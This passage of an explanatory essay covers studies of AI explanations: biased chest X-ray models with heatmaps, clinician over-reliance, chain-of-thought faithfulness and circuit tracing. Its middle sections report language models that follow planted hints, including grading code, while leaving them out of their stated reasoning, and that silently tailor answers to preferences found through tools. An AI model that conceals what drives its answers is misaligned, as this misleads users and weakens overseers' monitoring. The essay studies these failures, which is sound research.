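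Clinicians saw two cases without AI as a baseline. In six others, a model scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100. The model was a standard one in three of these cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

The trial registration, reproduced by Syfrah, describes three biased models. Each clinician saw one of them, which always gave a high score for one disease in certain patients:

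- pneumonia, if the patient was 80 or older
- heart failure, if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- COPD, if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. The researchers didn't tell the clinicians which kind of model they were seeing.

Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A late layer of the network produces coarse grids that show where certain patterns appear in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the diagnosis score responds to it, then adds the grids together. Clinicians saw the result as colours over the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist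 that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

### How the biased model affected accuracy

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how this changed.

| Support | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
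| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, a far larger change than the standard model's improvement. Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have done slight harm or recovered more than half the loss. Even at the top of that range, they fell well short of full protection.

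The biased models mainly reduced clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judge not to have it. This would be expected if clinicians believed the models, because all three gave high scores too often.

Answering a web survey differs from working on a hospital ward, and the participants were younger than average for their professions. They treat such patients themselves, but other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

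### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still raise average accuracy.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and the model is right about 70 of them. Without an explanation, the doctor accepts the model's diagnosis half the time. A merely persuasive explanation raises that to 80%, whether the model is right or wrong. With an informative explanation, the doctor accepts the model's diagnosis in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong.

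| Explanation | Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Correct final answers | Correct final answers if the model is right about only 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 | 38 |
| Informative | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 80 | 80 |

A persuasive explanation looks helpful as long as the model is usually right, and the harm appears only when the model gets worse. A study therefore has to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately, as Jabbour and colleagues did. Their heatmaps don't fit the persuasive row, because clinicians did no worse with them than without them when the model was biased, but the heatmaps don't fit the informative row either.

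### Why the heatmaps may have failed

The heatmap appeared only when the model rated a disease as likely, with a score above 50, so clinicians may have read it as support for the diagnosis. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of wrong advice create unwarranted trust.

The doctors may also have given the heatmaps little attention. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Lack of time could explain this result, as could a belief that explanations aren't worth reading.

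The third possibility is that clinicians looked at the heatmap and could not tell that the criterion was bad. To find the fault in the pneumonia model, they had to see that the colours lay on bone, infer that the model was estimating age, and object to that. The last step was hard because pneumonia really is more common in old age. The fault was that the model gave every patient over 80 a high score whatever the lungs looked like, which a heatmap of one patient can't show. Highlighting a region couldn't identify the filter in the COPD model either, because the filter changed the whole picture, like a sepia tint. Many participants also had no reason to look for such a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

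People also fill gaps in an explanation with guesses. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants mostly understood what was in each explanation, but when they wanted something that wasn't there, they often invented an answer without noticing. For example, some took a curve showing how the score would change with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake.

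Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out which conclusions an explanation can't support and supplies an explanation that can. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. This is encouraging for the third possibility, though recognising the limits of an explanation is easier than diagnosing a patient with a biased model's score on the screen.

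### Three levels of evaluation

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels, which Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, summarise:

- **Application-grounded:** experts use the explanations in a real task. The study by Jabbour and colleagues comes close to this, with written cases in place of patients.
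- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, do a simplified task. The study in which 200 people judged dog-breed networks with planted artefacts belongs here.
- **Functionally grounded:** a program computes a score and nobody looks at the explanation. Deletion tests are an example.

Few papers include a user study, partly because experts' time is expensive and scores can be computed without them. Researchers who rely on computed scores assume that people understand a model better when its explanations score higher. Baer and colleagues tested whether this holds for faithfulness, which they call "correctness".

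### Predicting a model's decisions

In forward simulation, researchers test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. A clinician who understood the biased pneumonia model could predict a high score from the patient's age alone, and would know to ignore that score.

Baer and colleagues gave the test to 200 people with university degrees, using invented data so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each item was a wandering curve of 200 points. A stretch of 30 points somewhere in the curve contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class. The simulated AI always classified the curve correctly.

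The researchers controlled the heatmap's correctness by sliding it sideways. At 100%, it marked the right stretch of the curve. At 70%, only 70% of the marked area lay on that stretch, and the rest lay on uninformative points beside it. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

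| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy of predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit both a fall of almost 15 points and no fall. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap change little. That may be right, but people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

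The participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but they still had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

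People were also poor judges of their own understanding. As a group, participants were correct 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Many studies ask users whether an explanation helped them, and this result suggests the answers can be misleading.

These results suggest that computed scores are a weak substitute for testing people. Even a heatmap that covered 70% of the right region was almost useless here. Every participant saw some kind of heatmap, so we can't tell from this study whether the poor ones were merely uninformative or drew attention away from the right place. Doctors looking at an X-ray might also be able to make sense of an imprecise heatmap by using knowledge that Baer and colleagues deliberately excluded.

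The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether people notice bad reasoning when an explanation describes it faithfully. Baer and colleagues propose testing this by varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately.

### What studies of medical images have found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured decisions reported an improvement. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two of these had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk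 of bias.

One of those eight separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmaps, and the last increase was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the six-point gain came from the prediction, but a study that compared only the first and last figures would have attributed it to explainable AI. When the heatmaps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

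In a larger experiment that directly tested over-reliance, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. People had designed these explanations by hand, so an unfaithful attribution method can't have caused the failure.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 with its estimate, and 14.3 when it also explained the estimate by comparison with typical examples. The drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

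Expertise may account for part of this variation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The study's 2025 preprint lists 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians as participants. They saw the model's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a written explanation from a language model.

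Every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The written explanations were especially persuasive and raised confidence even when the model was wrong. People often found vague ones more convincing. This resembles the persuasive row in the invented example. The physicians were better at resisting wrong outputs, and they did best when they saw only the prediction.

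### Studies in which explanations helped

The clearest contrary result comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with an AI's predictions, both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of diseased and healthy cases they got right, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, though 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 showed no change.

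These explanations named recognised warning signs of melanoma in the dermatologists' own vocabulary and marked where each one was, so a dermatologist could check whether it was there. A Grad-CAM heatmap on a chest X-ray provides nothing specific enough to check in this way. But the wording can't be the whole reason for the gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of explanation, found more trust and confidence but no improvement in accuracy. Trust rose most when the AI's reasons overlapped with the dermatologist's own. Such overlap is a sign that the reasons are plausible, and it could make a wrong output more convincing.

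Ud Din and colleagues also report two small studies of designs meant to prevent over-reliance. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of heatmaps, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs give doctors something to compare before they can accept an answer. The reviewers regard such example-based explanations as the most promising kind, but the largest study behind that view tested 118 people who were not medical experts and measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. Because so few clinicians were tested and the result for the sonographers was mixed, I would treat this approach as a good idea for a larger trial.

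Other positive results provide little evidence about over-reliance because of how the researchers set up the comparison. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found that 121 clinicians diagnosed throat infections more accurately with AI predictions and explanations than with a standard checklist. The AI's answers in the study were always right, so following them could only help. The gain also combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations.

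In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports the resulting suggestion that software should ask users to commit to a first diagnosis before it shows the AI's output. This is a small change, but it requires busy clinicians to make a full diagnosis every time, and they may not keep it up when the AI is usually right.

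Jabbour advises finding biased behaviour before a hospital starts using the model. Developers are better placed to do this than the clinicians in the study, each of whom saw the biased model's scores for only three patients. A developer could compare the pneumonia model's scores for many patients aged just under and just over 80, much as researchers can compare a model's results on X-rays with and without chest drains.

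## Language models that leave a hint out of their stated reasoning

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can give its reasons in plain sentences, but those sentences can leave out something that changed the answer. In *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (Redwood Research, 2026), thirty models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint towards one option. All thirty sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of the hint. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that switched most often, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint.

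For many of these models, including the GPT-5.6 ones, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning. A hint could appear in the full reasoning but not in the summary. That doesn't easily explain the whole result, because the older GPT-5 also shows only a summary yet mentioned hints fairly often.

### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its network takes in all the text so far, including what it has already written, calculates which tokens are likely to come next and adds one of them. It produces the reasons for an answer in the same way as the answer itself, with no separate procedure that inspects the network to find out where the answer came from.

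When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has given, the model writes reasons that fit the answer already in the text. Those reasons can't have produced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought (CoT), can affect it because the chain is part of the input when the model writes the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering.

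But the question is still part of the input too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes to an answer:

- question → reasoning → answer
- question → answer

If the direct route decides the answer, the reasoning can look plausible and agree with the answer without describing what produced it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that developers train models to imitate human writing and to produce text that looks good to people. They see this as a reason to expect readable chains of thought. But a model trained this way can learn what a good explanation looks like without learning to report what influenced its answer.

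### The hint test

Researchers can check for one kind of omission by planting an influence themselves:

1. Ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted option with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted option

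Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to an option it didn't choose. With the hint, it keeps its answer 60 times, switches to the hinted option 30 times and switches to one of the other two options 10 times. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 switches to the hinted option, the acknowledgment rate is 40%.

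Some of those 30 switches may be unrelated to the hint, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The 10 switches to the two other options suggest about five chance switches per option. That leaves about 25 switches caused by the hint, for a corrected rate of 12/25, or 48%.

Turpin and colleagues were the first to clearly demonstrate such omissions, in the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to a critical essay, *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, they used sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

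Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint and two sets of exam-style questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rates varied with the model and the hint. They ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7% over all the switches.

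| Claim in the hint | Switches to the hinted option | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

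The low rates for the first two hints are concerning because similar pressures are common in ordinary conversations. Users often mention what an expert thinks but rarely supply a stolen answer key.

### An answer defended with different reasons

Someone who sees only the final response may learn even less. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. The gap doesn't prove Young's suggestion that models suppress the information, because a short response has to leave things out. Still, the final response, which is the part users usually read, is a worse guide to a hint's influence than the chain of thought.

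A transcript from the Redwood Research study shows how misleading a response can be. DeepSeek-R1 had to decide what doctors should do about an 87-year-old patient who refused insulin and understood that she would die without it. The hint was grading code that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly favoured option C, which was to respect her refusal, while noting that the code accepted only B, and it ended by choosing C.

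The model nevertheless chose B in its final response. Its justification sounded reasonable and cited the patient's age, her isolation and the irreversibility of her decision. It did not mention the code, so a reader would have seen no sign of the hint.

### Why the rates differ between studies

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint, and these judges can disagree. For the insulin question, Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had acknowledged the hint, because its reasoning mentioned the code and its answer changed to match. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had not, because the reasoning argued against relying on the code.

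Such disagreements can change a model's rate a lot. Young scored the same transcripts once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% by the first method and 98.9% by the second. A companion paper by Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is therefore not an objective property that a single number can capture.

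The early results are hard to compare with later ones. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. Redwood Research also found a much higher rate than Chen and colleagues, but came close to their figure when it used Claude 3 Opus as the judge.

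An automated research system ran the Redwood study's experiments under human direction, and the researcher in charge is about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions are correct. One of them is that every model acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some models might have found the right answers without the hint, but the median gap was still 19 points after excluding questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided. Models therefore omit the hint more often when it is right, which is when readers have less reason to look for an omission.

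### Preferences found in an email

Models increasingly work as agents, using tools to read emails, search the web or retrieve documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acknowledges a user's preference that it finds through these tools. In one scenario, the model advises on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains signs of the user's political views.

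The researchers put these signs either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They also either summarised the preference or supplied raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They then counted how often an answer matched the preference and how often the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to it:

silent adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those with a stated intention)

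If half the answers match the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 60% of those, the rate of silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

All 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, stated the intention less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The models also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference.

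A model's answer can match a preference without being caused by it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the preference. They used identical wording in the message and the tool result, so the difference between the two came from how the text reached the model.

### Whether the remaining reasons are false

Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it does state. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network performs a huge number of operations, so any readable account has to omit most of them. Even *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which warns against trusting these accounts, does not require them to include every internal step, but it does ask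 that the stated steps affect the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this on three small models. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. The researchers then replaced those chains with three dots and had the models answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The text had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

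A hint can also affect the answer through the model's written reasoning without being mentioned there. To test this, a researcher can remove the hint from the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the reasoning carried some of the hint's effect. Zaman and Srivastava used this kind of analysis and found that unmentioned hints worked partly through the chain of thought.

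*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* proposes that the hint nudges the model towards some arguments and away from others as it writes. The model may leave the hint out because mentioning it doesn't help it reach an answer. The arguments in the text would then be real causes of the answer, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model had favoured them, which could be what matters most to someone contesting a decision.

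Another argument by Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They had the models write many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With the Stanford professor's suggestion, this chance reached nearly 90% after 16 attempts for one model. Extra attempts made little difference for hints given as tags or black squares. But even if each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 81% of the time, and users normally read only one chain.

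### When the answer depends on written reasoning

Some tasks have too many steps that depend on earlier ones for a model to complete them without writing anything down. A network passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and it can send the results back to the first layer only by writing a token and reading it in again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, can perform at most 11,662 basic operations one after another before it has to write a token.

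In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how much a model's written reasoning matters by changing it. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer and altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was right. They then cut off everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

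| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic and professional knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy questions, the model usually continued as if the altered step were not there. The alterations differed between the sets, but changing only numbers still led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. These results show that the text affects answers more when the task is hard for the model. They don't show that the text is a complete account, and a model may be easier to mislead when it is uncertain of an answer.

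In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with hints to the answers. Some hints were too complex to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

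This is strong evidence that hard reasoning leaves traces in the text, but METR's standard was deliberately relaxed. Suppose a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model could write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR would count this as faithful because the steps are there, even though the model gave a false source for them. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often.

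Newer models also leave hints out of their stated reasoning. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, compared simple hints with hints that required a calculation, such as finding the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4 and converting it to a letter. With simple hints, the share of answers that followed the hint without mentioning it exceeded the no-hint baseline in all 11 models, by 3 to 38 percentage points, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most about 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation.

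Which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multiplications like the one above without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. As models improve, they may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they didn't need to, but future training could change that.

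For many decisions about people, a model's stated reasoning offers limited reassurance, because the model can leave out a reason that takes only one step to apply. For example, it may reject a loan application because of the applicant's address without mentioning the address. It would be more likely to write out a long calculation of the applicant's debts.

### Changing the prompt instead of reading the reasons

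Changing the prompt and running the model again, as the hint test does, is a more direct way to find out what an answer depends on. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, use this approach to search for a smallest set of words or sentences whose removal would change some property of the output, such as its political leaning. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that might have helped the customer who was refused a phone contract, adapted to text that varies from run to run.

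The program:

1. runs the prompt several times
2. has a classifier score each output for the property
3. combines the scores, for example by averaging them
4. hides one word at a time and repeats the runs
5. reports every word whose removal takes the combined score past a chosen threshold
6. tries combinations of the remaining words

Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, an old language model. The stories were negative on average, though some were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average became positive. The model still wrote some negative stories, but less often.

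Applied to a hint test, this method could identify the professor's opinion as the reason the model switched its answer, even if the stated reasoning never mentioned it. It doesn't require access to the model's internals or rely on the model's own account. A chain of thought may describe the steps between the prompt and the answer, but this method doesn't.

The results also depend on the number of runs. In a study of news headlines, Goethals and colleagues had two small models write articles and looked for headline words that made most of the articles lean right. They ran each version of a headline ten times and reported a word if hiding it left fewer than five right-leaning articles. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and hiding a certain word has no effect, ten runs would still produce fewer than five such articles about one time in six, and the method would wrongly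 report the word.

For OLMo, one of the two models, the program found an average of 4.77 explanations per headline out of the five allowed, and nearly all were single words. Each word may have mattered, but hiding almost any word in a short headline may also disturb the model enough to change its output, much as grey squares can disturb an image classifier. More runs would reduce chance errors but not errors caused by this disturbance.

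Searching a long prompt also takes many runs. A 50-word prompt has 1,225 pairs of words, so testing every word and every pair ten times would take 12,750 runs. Testing whole sentences instead takes fewer runs but gives a coarser explanation.

A model's stated reasons can help a developer narrow the search for what caused a decision. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is missed payments, the developer can remove them from the application and run it again. If the model still refuses the loan, the missed payments weren't necessary for the refusal. Another problem in the application may have been enough by itself. The developer also has to test details that the reasoning leaves out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions for features that significantly change a model's decisions but do not appear in its reasoning. It found several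 in the hiring task.

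## A language model that described one way of adding and used another

Changing the prompt can show what an answer depends on, but not the steps the model takes to reach it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have traced some of those steps for simple sums. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But inside the network, the researchers found one path that estimated the sum's rough size and another that worked out its last digit.

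### Two paths to 95

The paths consist of features, which are patterns of activity in a language model that stand for something, such as a number ending in 6. The table gives the researchers' labels for the main features.

| Path | Input | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | Sum ends in 5 |

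The two results determine the answer only when combined. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a path of intermediate precision.

The combination step works like a memorised table of single-digit sums. Some step of this kind is necessary, because a feature becomes active only when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose that a single feature had to respond to every pair of digits with a sum of 5, and that the first digit contributes a and the second b. Then:

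(a₁ + b₄) + (a₂ + b₃) = (a₁ + b₃) + (a₂ + b₄)

The left side covers 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which should both activate the feature. If both are above the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too, although they add up to 4 and 6. The network therefore needs features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, before it can represent the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues also analysed the conversational version of the question and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method when it was chatting. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a different process. Carrying the 1 does prove that the answer is 95, so the model's reply would be a good justification, even though it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

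### Drawing a graph of the calculation

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, because features share neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. Each layer of a language model contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The replacement keeps the attention and substitutes features for the neurons, 30 million of them in the largest version for Haiku. Its training minimises:

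error in reproducing the neurons' output + penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features inactive, so only about 235 are active at each token on average. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is especially active. For addition, they could also plot its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For a given prompt, a program then draws arrows between the active features:

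strength of arrow = activation of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, much as the contributions in the lender's formula add up to a score. For the sum to hold, the researchers keep the attention fixed and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The program also deletes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

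### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They usually reversed a feature's activation, a stronger change than switching it off. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed and the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

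The features for "sum is near 92" stayed mostly intact in these tests, which is a better reason to doubt that the model carried the 1. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens. The answer 98 doesn't show whether the model carried the 1, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that contains no sums, such as when the model was about to write the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They had labelled the features before making the change, so they could not have fitted the labels to the result.

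The same method can test a medical suggestion. The model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The preeclampsia features were therefore a cause of the first suggestion, though this was a textbook case.

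### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The largest replacement for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In tests on a smaller model, a replacement running without corrections chose the same next token as the original in only half the cases, though the researchers had left out the easiest cases.

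Holding attention fixed can hide the most important step. When asked which of three years World War II ended in, the model correctly picked B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following the letter B, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious code when the request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

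The replacement can also reproduce the right output through a different computation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged more and more after that. The researchers caution that safety checks using these graphs have a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters, so a graph without warning signs is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

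### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Internal features can also help people correct a model's criteria. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

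The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find readable features, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation x from a small number of features:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder can't rebuild. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's error:

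effect of feature i = error with fᵢ set to zero − normal error

Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated each feature's effect with a version of integrated gradients. They inspected each of the 67 influential features this identified, judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession, and switched those off.

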